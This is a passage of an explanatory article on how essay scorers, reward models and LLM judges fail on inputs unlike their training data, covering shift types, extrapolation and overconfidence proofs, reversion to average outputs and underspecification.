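# How learned models fail at judgement tasks when inputs differ from their training data

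## Judgement tasks and the ways inputs can differ from training data

Automated essay scoring uses a computer model to predict the mark that a human grader would give an essay. Testing organisations built the earlier systems by training models on essays that people had already marked, so that the models learned to predict marks from measurable features of the text, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. Suppose a school trains such a model on its pupils' essays and its teachers' grades, and someone later gives it an essay written by a newspaper columnist or by a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The model returns a grade in the usual format, but nothing in its training shows whether a teacher would agree with that grade.

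A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The problem also arises outside schools, since models trained on human judgements now rank chatbot answers, flag harmful text and estimate clinical risk.

The closest measured case comes from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate admissions test usually taken by adults rather than school pupils. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten LLMs from 2023 and 2024 write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions. All 2,000 essays were scored by e-rater, the scoring engine of the testing company ETS, and by professional GRE raters who did not know that machines had written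 any of them. GPT-4o's essays received a mean score of 4.67 out of 6 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater. For the original Llama, the weakest of the ten, the means were 1.82 and 4.04. The raters gave 78% of Llama's essays a 2 or below, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or above.

The features that e-rater computes help to explain this. They include statistics on errors of grammar, usage and mechanics, the number and length of the essay's discourse units, and the average length of its words. Llama's essays had fewer mechanical errors and longer discourse units than a sample of human essays on the same questions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such features are enough for scoring human writing but not for text with almost faultless language and shallow content. Clean grammar is then a proxy feature, meaning that it is associated with quality in the training data but is not itself quality.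 Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the scores, because the gap ranged from 0.30 points for Gemini to 2.22 for Llama. The study covers only two questions and LLMs that are now old, and it relies on earlier work to show that e-rater agrees well with people on human essays.

### Why errors in judgement stay hidden

Essay grading is a judgement task, meaning that considered human or expert opinion sets the right answer and nobody can check it easily. Much of programming is easier to check. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task from the test suite of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. The task is to speed up a Python tool for testing trading strategies while preserving everything the tool does, which takes human programmers about eight hours. Checking the result should take far less time, since one can run the old and new versions on the same inputs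 and compare their outputs and running times.

The only way to check an essay's mark is to have a second reader mark it, which takes as much work as the first marking, and the two readers may disagree. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units.

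The more human markers disagree, the more essays a school needs to check its model for bias. As a rough example, suppose marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the school wants to know whether its model marks 3 points too high on average. If the model's marks scatter around a human's as widely as two markers' do at the 0.47 end, the gap on a single essay has a standard deviation of about 10.3 points. The school then needs about 47 freshly marked essays before a 3-point bias is two standard errors from zero, compared with about six at the 0.93 end.

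That calculation assumes a bias across all essays, but an error confined to one kind of essay is harder to see because it barely moves the average. If one essay in twenty came from GPT-4o and the model overrated those by 0.65 points, as e-rater did, the mean of the whole batch would rise by only about 0.03 points. A wrong grade is also hard to spot individually because it looks like any other grade, whereas faulty code often crashes or fails a test, and a wrong sum tends to surface when the accounts do not balance.

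The human ratings that models are compared with can also shift. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that admissions staff gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought "very likely" to be machine-written. The staff may have penalized suspected machine authorship, or those essays may have been worse, and we can't tell which from the average ratings alone. The GRE raters did not suspect machine authorship, so a penalty for it is unlikely to explain the gap between their scores and e-rater's.

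### Reward models and LLM judges

A judge is any learned model that outputs a verdict, score or preference on a judgement task, and the generator is the model whose outputs it assesses. Older judges include e-rater, while chatbot developers mostly use reward models and LLM judges.

A reward model gives each response a single number, r, and learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one. The usual link between the numbers and the preferences is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

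P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If essay a scores 2.0 and essay b scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers essay a. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. Here the penalty is 0.20 if they chose essay a and 1.70 if they chose essay b.

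The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A reward of 2.0, unlike a grade of 2, therefore means nothing on its own. If the training pairs contain only school essays, the model can learn which of two school essays is better, but not where a columnist's essay belongs on the same scale.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across many pairs where a calibrated judge favours one response with 0.82 confidence, people prefer that response about 82% of the time. A judge can be calibrated on school essays but not on other essays.

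An LLM judge is a large language model that gives its verdict in text, guided by written instructions, further training (fine-tuning) or both. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate psychology assignments without showing them any marked examples. Each model gave a percentage mark and stated its confidence, but the researchers found the confidence statements uninformative and left them out of the analysis. Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to identify for an LLM judge. The school in the example knows which essays it trained on, whereas an LLM has learned from a vast body of text and later rounds of feedback that its developer seldom publishes in full.

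People already use such verdicts for more than marking. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its own research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On the scale used, which the research group Epoch AI devised, an AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, that Claude then examined how the work was done, and that a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

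Whether a model led a piece of work or only collaborated on it is a matter of judgement, with no reference answer to check against. Business Today, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic hopes that the public and governments will use figures like this one to follow the speed of AI development. The risk doesn't show that the ratings are wrong, but confirming them independently would take people who know the work and have time to read the records.

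### Covariate, label and concept shift

In essay grading, the input x is the text of an essay, and the right verdict y is the grade that careful graders would give. p(x) describes how often each kind of essay occurs, p(y) how often each grade occurs, and p(y|x) how often essays of a given kind receive each grade. Distribution shifts differ in which of these quantities changes.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The columnist's essay is an example if teachers would mark it by the same standard as pupils' essays. The mismatch can also come from the training data. Developers who lack essays at some score levels sometimes add machine-written ones, and *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (2026) warns that these tend to be more sophisticated than student writing, so the model trains on texts unlike those it will grade.

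Label shift is a change in the proportion of each grade, p(y), while the distribution of texts within each grade, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a model is trained on essays from a school where 20% earn the top grade, then used at a school where 50% do. Take an essay whose measured features are three times as common among top-grade essays as among the rest. Its odds of a top grade are 3 × 20/80 (a 43% chance) at the old school and 3 × 50/50 (a 75% chance) at the new one. A model that keeps the old proportions will therefore mark too low at the new school, even though the graders' standards haven't changed.

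Something close to this happens between universities. In the assignments that Corsi and colleagues collected, the mean mark was 68.0 at Cambridge, 62.5 at Manchester Metropolitan and 62.6 at Nottingham. The spread of marks also differed, but so did the assignments and marking criteria, so this is not a pure case. For each of the three LLMs tested, the prompt that gave the smallest error included the local proportions of grades. Agreement with human markers still varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best method at Cambridge reached 0.616, while the best at Manchester Metropolitan reached only 0.345.

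In concept shift, the rule that connects text to grade, p(y|x), changes. A school that used to reward clear structure might start rewarding the handling of opposing views, so that an essay that once earned a B now gets a C. Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Rubrics Change*, using 500 essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. Each essay has human labels under six scoring guides, or rubrics, so the researchers can vary the rule while keeping the text fixed. They fine-tuned a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, on some rubrics and had it apply others that it could read but had not trained on. When the essays were also new to the model, it matched the human label 39.9% of the time on a five-level scale. Accuracy rose to 47.0% when training included the test essays with human labels under the training rubrics only. Part of the difficulty therefore came from the unfamiliar essays,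 in addition to the unfamiliar rule.

A different division is useful when data come from identifiable groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, separates domain generalisation, where the test cases come from groups absent in training, from subpopulation shift, where the groups are the same but their proportions change. Essays from a school that supplied no training data are a case of domain generalisation. If the same schools send essays in new proportions, this is subpopulation shift, and the model may do badly on a group that was rare in training even if its average performance looks fine. On all ten datasets, models trained by standard methods performed substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution.

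However, Koh and colleagues chose those datasets because performance drops on them, and they also describe real shifts that caused no appreciable drop. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French, reports scoring models that did slightly better on a second set of essays while human raters did worse. The raters did worse because they lost the advantage of being compared partly with themselves. A rater typically supplied half of the reference score in the first set, but at most a tenth in the second. The size of a measured drop therefore depends on how people construct the reference as well as on the model.

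### Prompts, responses and selection

The input to a judge usually has two parts, the prompt (the essay question, or a chatbot user's request) and the response, and either can differ from the training data while the other does not. In the GRE study, the questions were ordinary and only the writers were new. In the opposite case, a familiar population of students answers a question that was not in the training data. Studies of LLM scorers have seldom tested this case rigorously, according to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). One example it gives is an earlier study that fine-tuned GPT models on 3,192 English-test essays and reported high agreement with human scores. The test essays answered the same eight questions as the training essays, so the result doesn't show how well the models would score answers to a new question.

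Selection produces a shift that depends on the judge. Suppose an LLM writes a hundred essays and only the one the judge scores highest goes forward. Even if the hundred are ordinary, the chosen essay is atypical because it was selected for its high score, which may reflect its quality or an error in its favour. Stronger selection moves the chosen essays further from those used to measure the judge's accuracy. It becomes overoptimisation when it continues past the point where true quality stops rising.

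### Linear and non-linear models

How a judge behaves after any of these shifts depends partly on its mathematical form. A linear model adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature. For example, if a crude essay scorer uses the formula grade = 1 + 0.005 × number of words, a hundred extra words add half a point however long the essay already is. At 2,000 words the formula gives a grade of 11 on a six-point scale, but anyone who reads the formula can predict this error.

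A second model is the same except that it also subtracts 0.01 from the grade for every word beyond 700. This bend makes it non-linear. The two models give identical grades to every essay of up to 700 words, but at 1,000 words the first gives 6 and the second gives 3. If the second model added 0.01 per extra word instead, it would give 9. A common type of neural network consists of a great many such bends, over features that nobody chose by hand, so its behaviour on one range of inputs does not determine its behaviour on another.

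A linear model can still be wrong. True quality may not rise at a fixed rate, and if length and good argument always went together in the training essays, even a linear model has no basis for deciding how much each contributed to the grades. But its rate of change is the same everywhere, so it only has to be found once. With nonlinear models, if every training essay is under 700 words, many different rules fit the training grades equally well, which researchers call underspecification. Ten thousand more school essays under 700 words would not distinguish between these rules, but a single 1,000-word essay graded by a trusted reader might.

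## What neural networks output far from their training data: proofs and experiments

Training restricts how a network behaves outside the range of its data. A network with enough bends could in principle do anything there, but the procedure that fits it to the data also makes some rules more likely than others. Researchers have proved or measured several regularities in how trained networks behave far from their data, and these seem at first to conflict. Outputs continue in straight lines without limit and classifiers become ever more certain, yet on many unfamiliar images networks' outputs move back towards the average answer in their training data.

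### Straight-line extrapolation

Most of the proofs concern networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called a bias, with the weights and bias learned in training. The unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its output bends where the total crosses zero. Because a network has finitely many units, its output bends only finitely many times along any straight path away from the training data. After the last bend, the output changes at a constant rate.

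That argument doesn't show how far away the last bend lies. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a result about how quickly the output straightens. Its Theorem 1 applies to a two-layer ReLU network trained to minimise squared loss, the square of the gap between prediction and target. The theorem also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, its starting weights are random with a particular scaling, and training uses gradient descent (adjusting the weights little by little to reduce the loss) with infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, but they make training equivalent to kernel regression, which is much easier to analyse.

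Let v be any direction from the origin, t the distance travelled along it, and h the length of a further step. If f is the trained network, the theorem states that

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v × h as t → ∞

where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and on the training data. The slope over the step comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. The departure from a straight line therefore shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), so that going ten times as far out makes the bound on it about ten times smaller.

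Real networks behaved the same way in experiments. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to networks' predictions outside the training range, the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. This held across different network depths, widths and training settings. The predictions began to straighten almost immediately outside the training data.

Suppose a network learns x² accurately on the interval from −1 to 1 and, above 1, continues in a straight line with the slope it has at x = 1, which is 2. Its prediction there is 2x − 1, so its error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)². At x = 3, for example, it predicts 5, but the true value is 9. The error grows from 0.01 at x = 1.1 to 4 at x = 3 and 81 at x = 10. Someone who tested the network only slightly outside its training range would see almost no error.

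Modern language models mostly use smoother units than ReLUs. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks with several kinds of unit to fit x² between −3 and 3. One kind was the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. The GELU network's output grew roughly linearly on both sides of the training range. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but the network contained some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, which are flat at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both networks fitted the training range almost exactly, so their accuracy there did not show how differently they would go wrong outside it.

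A network that extrapolates in straight lines can do well when the target function is linear. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives a condition for this, under the same assumptions about the network and its training. If the region covered by the training distribution contains a connected set that every ray from the origin crosses, the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of training examples grows. When the researchers restricted some inputs to negative values, or held one of them constant, the extrapolation errors became much larger.

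An ordinary linear model can recover a linear rule under a weaker condition. Its training examples can all lie on one side of the origin, as long as the features vary independently enough to separate their effects. In essay scoring, word counts and error counts are never negative, so the raw features would not meet the network's condition even if grades were a linear function of them. A developer can give each feature both positive and negative values by subtracting its average, but the training essays may still lack some combinations of features, a problem the next section covers.

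Networks also extrapolate better when their inputs already contain the nonlinearity the task requires. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how bodies move under gravity, and the networks extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. They did better when the researchers added an input for each pair of bodies, calculated from the law of gravity, which left only linear steps to learn. This remedy is of little use for judgement tasks such as grading essays, because nobody has a comparable formula for an essay's quality.

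### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as pass and fail. It computes a number f_k, called a logit, for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of class k is e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r. With two classes, this formula reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, the same function used for reward models.

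When logits extrapolate along straight lines, a classifier's confidence can rise without any better evidence. Suppose the logit difference in favour of "pass" is 2t, where t is again the distance from the origin. The classifier's confidence is then 0.88 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 5. It rises only because the input lies farther out along the same line.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these networks make high-confidence predictions far from their training data in nearly every direction. Their proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays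 inside it.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a straight line. This line cannot return to a region after leaving it, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. One class has the largest value of v_k · x, except for a negligible set of inputs where two classes tie. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 1. The proof applies however the network was trained and however deep it is, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

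A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all logits by a constant, called the temperature. The classifier still becomes overconfident, but farther from the training data. With a temperature of 10, the classifier in the example reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at t = 50 instead of t = 5.

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but the pixels of an image have a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the network assigned one category a confidence of 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When they clipped the enlarged values to the permitted brightness range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the training set, still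 received a confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore give extreme confidence on valid images too, at least on ones constructed for the purpose.

Training the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence, raised the median multiplier from 8.1 to 45.3. The same training left the median at 9.9 for a network trained on a similar set with a hundred classes, although that network no longer gave overconfident answers for images forced back into the valid range.

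### Reversion to the average answer

On images that are unfamiliar in more ordinary ways, networks often become less extreme. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe this as reversion to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(f, y_i)

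Here y_1 to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss function. With squared loss, the optimal constant is the average label, so an essay scorer would give every essay the average grade. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct class. Their optimal constant is the proportion of each class in the training data, so if 20% of the training essays got an A, the classifier would give every essay a 20% chance of an A.

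The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on nine kinds of shifted data.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kinds of photograph with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Artistic renditions of the same classes |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches of the same classes |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
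| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Skin lesion images | Images from patients in other countries |
| UTKFace portraits, for predicting age | Blurred portraits |
| Amazon product reviews | Reviews by other users that the network misclassified |

To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average probability this classifier gave to the correct answer on the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As the OOD score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant. This trend held for classification, for numerical prediction and for networks that predicted the reward of different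 actions.

The OOD score measures whether data look different from the training data. For the datasets in the study, a higher score generally went with worse performance, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a network will handle the data badly. For example, the classifier could easily distinguish the training essays about dogs from the full training set, so those essays would get a high score even though the essay scorer was trained on all of them.

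The researchers traced the effect to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming signals by a table of weights and adds biases. They found that the weights respond strongly to only a few patterns of signal, which familiar inputs mostly produce. Signals from unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less closely, so the multiplication makes them smaller, and the shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. By the last layers, little of the input remains and the biases dominate. The researchers also calculated what a late layer would output if its incoming signal were zero, and the result closely matched the optimal constant.

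Some of the networks predicted both a value and the uncertainty around it. For these networks, the optimal constant output has a large uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs. Smaller outputs alone would not explain this growth, though they could explain nearly equal class probabilities, which small logits produce whatever the cause.

The same paper includes a proof of part of the mechanism for deep ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. The final signal is small whenever an input's signals in any layer have little component along one particular direction. If the network ends with a bias term, that term is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples that the network separates by the smallest margin. The bias is close to the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The evidence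 that real unfamiliar inputs have little component along that direction comes from the researchers' measurements, not the proof.

Kang and colleagues also report two cases where reversion fails. In the first, they altered images of handwritten digits with a standard adversarial method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than the originals, but the outputs moved away from the optimal constant and the internal signals grew. The second case involved the network that predicted age from portraits. Blurring the portraits moved its predictions closer to the constant, but adding specks of random noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, texture was a proxy feature, as clean grammar was for e-rater.

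The evidence on text is limited to one dataset, Amazon reviews, and one small model, DistilBERT, which was also the only transformer tested. To strengthen the shift, the researchers kept only the new reviews that DistilBERT had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection could explain some of the movement towards the constant.

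### Larger inputs and different inputs

Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary images agree with reversion better than their theorem might suggest. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs from its ten classes. Average confidence fell to 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.74 on pictures of classrooms, neither of which belong to those classes. But when the researchers adjusted noise to raise the network's confidence, the average was 1.00.

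These figures also show how incomplete reversion can be. The ten classes are equally common in CIFAR-10, so a network that output its optimal constant would have a confidence of 0.10. The network's confidence fell only to 0.80, so it was still confidently assigning house numbers to classes such as automobiles.

The findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies when an input is scaled up without changing its pattern, whereas the experiments on reversion mostly changed the pattern. With a single input feature, such as x in the x² example, an input can leave the training range only by moving farther along the same line. An image has thousands of features, so its pattern can be entirely new while every pixel stays within the usual range.

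Both effects can occur in the same network. In a ReLU classifier with two classes and no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the logits by the same number. Suppose a familiar input gives a logit difference of 4, and therefore a confidence of 0.98, while an unfamiliar input of the same size gives a difference of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55. Multiplying every feature of the unfamiliar input by 20 raises the difference to 4 and the confidence to 0.98. The main proof by Kang and colleagues concerns networks of this form, but it limits inputs to a length of at most 1, so it doesn't cover the enlarged input.

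Rocha and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation. They expect divergence in networks that output an unrestricted number and have no normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a standard range. Softmax probabilities cannot diverge, since they always lie between 0 and 1, but a classifier can still give one class a probability of 1, which is about as far from the average answer as it can get. Normalisation does not seem to be decisive for reversion either. Kang and colleagues trained small image networks with and without such layers, and the internal signals behaved similarly in both. The number of input features and the way the inputs change seem to matter more, although nobody has yet worked out exactly when reversion occurs.

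### Extreme scores and average scores from judges

None of these experiments tested a model that grades essays or ranks chatbot answers, so any conclusions drawn from them about such models are inferences.

A reward model outputs a number with no upper or lower limit. If a property it measures, such as length or the density of technical terms, goes beyond anything in the training data, the score may keep rising at the same rate as at the edge of the data, even though readers might have stopped caring or begun to object long before. A developer who plots the scores can easily spot an extreme value. It is harder to notice if the system limits scores to a six-point scale, because a raw score of 11 then appears as an ordinary 6.

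Reversion produces errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a school's training essays had a mean grade of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1, and that on unfamiliar essays the model keeps only a tenth of its usual response to the text. An essay that deserves a 6 then receives 3.84, and one that deserves a 1 receives 3.34. If one essay in twenty is unfamiliar, the standard deviation of the whole batch falls by only about 2.5%, so the marks would look normal to someone checking the totals. Rocha and colleagues argue that, for networks in general, a plausible middling value is in some respects more dangerous than a visibly absurd one because it arouses less suspicion.

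In that example the marks are badly compressed, but the better essay still gets the higher mark. Kang and colleagues measured how close outputs came to the optimal constant and did not test whether they stayed in the correct order. Compression alone is enough to cause problems for a school that needs to know who passed. A company that only wants the better of two chatbot answers could tolerate compression if the order were reliable.

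Reward models learn from pairs of responses, so their optimal constant is different. A model that ignored its input would give every response the same score, and so each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Reversion in a reward model should therefore shrink the gaps between scores. The gap of 1.5 in the earlier example might shrink to 0.15, which would lower the probability from 0.82 to 0.54. Software that only selects the higher score would choose the same response in both cases, so its choice would not reflect the lower confidence.

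Adversarial changes to an image, which exploit a network's errors, moved the output away from the constant. Choosing the highest-reward response out of many also favours errors, though more weakly. So reversion to the constant may offer little protection in the cases where people rely most on the score.

Developers have some control over a network's fallback answer, because that answer depends on the loss function. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the payoff of each available action on CIFAR-10 images. Naming the right class earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the average payoff of naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on its optimal constant prediction abstains. The network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the images.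 An ordinary classifier trained on the same images had no option to abstain. An essay scorer trained with squared loss similarly has no such option, and its fallback is an ordinary grade.

### How far the results carry over to transformers

LLM judges and most current reward models are transformers, which differ from the networks in these proofs. Their input is text made from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can scale it up as Hein and colleagues scaled up an image. Transformers also usually contain normalisation layers, which limit how large the internal signals can grow. Scaling up the input therefore can't produce unlimited confidence, as it does in the proofs, but a score can still go well beyond the range seen in training.

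Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit the limits of simpler networks. Each transformer block contains an ordinary feed-forward network, usually with GELU or similar units, and anything the transformer computes through that network can go wrong once the signals leave the range seen in training. This is plausible, but they infer it from the design of transformers, and their curve-fitting measurements come from small networks with one hidden layer. They also don't establish how often unfamiliar text pushes the internal signals out of range. Xu and colleagues suggest that prior training on large amounts of unlabelled text may help by mapping new inputs to internal representations similar to ones the model already handles.

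Text has no maximum length, so a model can receive inputs longer than any it was trained on. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied small transformers that receive a list of numerical examples and predict the value for a new case, along with the uncertainty. Transformers combine information from different positions through attention, which gives each position a weight. The study compared plain weighted sums with normalised attention, which divides the weights by their total to produce a weighted average. Both versions were trained on lists of 64 to 128 examples and tested on lists of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, errors rose sharply without normalisation but remained stable with it.

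Their theory explains the difference. They show that attention layers can carry out a standard calculation that approaches the right answer in steps, one per layer. When the layers sum over n examples, each added example increases the total, so the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A step size suited to 128 examples can therefore overshoot with 200. Averaging makes the largest safe step independent of n.

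Standard LLMs already use normalised attention, which is reassuring for judges that read long texts. However, even with normalisation, errors for a given number of layers still grew as the lists became longer. In a demonstration on house prices in Sacramento, the transformer's predictions closely matched those of an exact statistical method, except in areas with no nearby houses. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training will find them, as Kang, Lee and Cheng point out.

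*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) bears more closely on how likely training is to find weights that work at every length. Zhu and Chiang calculate what fraction of a small transformer's weight settings, within fixed limits, solve a task perfectly for every binary string of length n. As n grows, the fraction stays roughly constant for reporting the first symbol, shrinks like 1/(n log n) for deciding whether ones are in the majority, and shrinks like 1/n³ for reporting the symbol at a requested position.

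The majority task shows why solutions become rarer. A network that answers "yes" when more than 50.5% of the symbols are ones is always right on strings of 51 symbols, because the closest cases are 25 ones (49.0%) and 26 ones (51.0%). On strings of 511 symbols, it is wrong whenever there are 256, 257 or 258 ones, which happens in about one random string in ten. The shorter strings could not have revealed this error, because a cut-off of 50.5% gives the same answers on all of them as the correct cut-off of 50%.

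Zhu and Chiang trained transformers on strings of up to 51 symbols, with 20 runs for each task, and tested them on strings about ten times as long. With the model suited to each task, accuracy was 100% for the first symbol, 82.6% for the majority and 59.6% for the requested position, where guessing would give 50%. This order matches that of the calculated fractions of exact solutions. However, a model that encoded positions differently did slightly better on the majority task, at 87.5%, even though its fraction of exact solutions shrinks faster.

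The requested-position task is hard because small errors in the weights grow with the position, and one of these errors grows with the square of the position. Redesigning the model so that this error no longer grew with length raised accuracy on the long strings from 59.6% to 85.1%. These transformers had a single layer and no normalisation layers, so the percentages are weak evidence about an LLM judge, but the same sources of error could still affect one. A judge that has to find a particular claim deep in a long report faces a similar task, and good results on short reports would not establish that it can do this.

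## Many rules fit the same training labels

How a network extrapolates depends on the rule it has learned within its training range, and the training labels seldom determine that rule completely. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this underspecification through a set of near-optimal rules. Let P be the distribution of the training cases, F the set of rules that a model could represent, and R_P(f) the average loss of rule f on cases drawn from P. The near-optimal set is

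F_ε = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where R_min is the lowest average loss that any rule in F achieves and ε is a small tolerance. D'Amour and colleagues define the set in words and fix no value for ε, but a sensible choice is the smallest difference that the developer's test data could detect. Training is underspecified if it could return many different members of this set. That does no harm until the model meets cases from elsewhere, where the members may give different answers.

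Developers usually check a model on held-out data, meaning cases from P that they kept out of training. The score on those cases estimates R_P(f). Every rule in the set has nearly the same R_P(f), so developers cannot use the score to choose among them, and a larger held-out set only makes the estimate more precise.

### A short, well-argued essay

Suppose a school wants a model that passes well-argued essays. Half of its training essays are long and well argued, and the other half are short and poorly argued.

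| Kind of essay | Share of training essays | Rule: pass if well argued | Rule: pass if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, well argued | 50% | Pass | Pass |
| Short, poorly argued | 50% | Fail | Fail |
| Short, well argued | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Long, poorly argued | 0% | Fail | Pass |

The two rules agree on every essay from this school, including the held-out ones, but a single short, well-argued essay separates them.

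Some real essays are short and well argued, but a few of these may not be enough to reveal that a model is judging by length. If they make up one essay in a thousand, a held-out set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the length rule scores 99.8% instead of 100%, and a developer could easily blame a marking error.

Many other rules lie between these two. Suppose each essay has a quality of +1 or −1 and a length of +1 or −1, and the model's score is w × quality + (1 − w) × length, with w between 0 and 1. Quality and length are equal for every training essay, so every value of w produces the same training scores. A short, well-argued essay scores w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, which ranges from −1 to +1 depending on w.

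Researchers call reliance on a proxy feature such as length "shortcut learning". It can have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule for those photographs uses the ink. This is a structural failure, meaning that the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. Retraining the network or adding photographs from the same clinics wouldn't remove the shortcut. In the essay example, by contrast, a model could ignore length and lose no accuracy on the school's own essays.

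If the failure is structural, networks trained in the same way should share the same defect. But if the cause is underspecification, they may differ, because chance events in training determine which near-optimal rule each network learns.

### Retraining the same model

D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same model many times, usually changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on held-out data, then compared them on stress tests.

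One of their language experiments comes close to a judgement task. The model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the correct scores come from people. The researchers used a 340-million-parameter version of BERT, an early transformer language model. They pretrained it five times on Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned each of the five copies 20 times on the human scores. The resulting models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.87 and 0.90.

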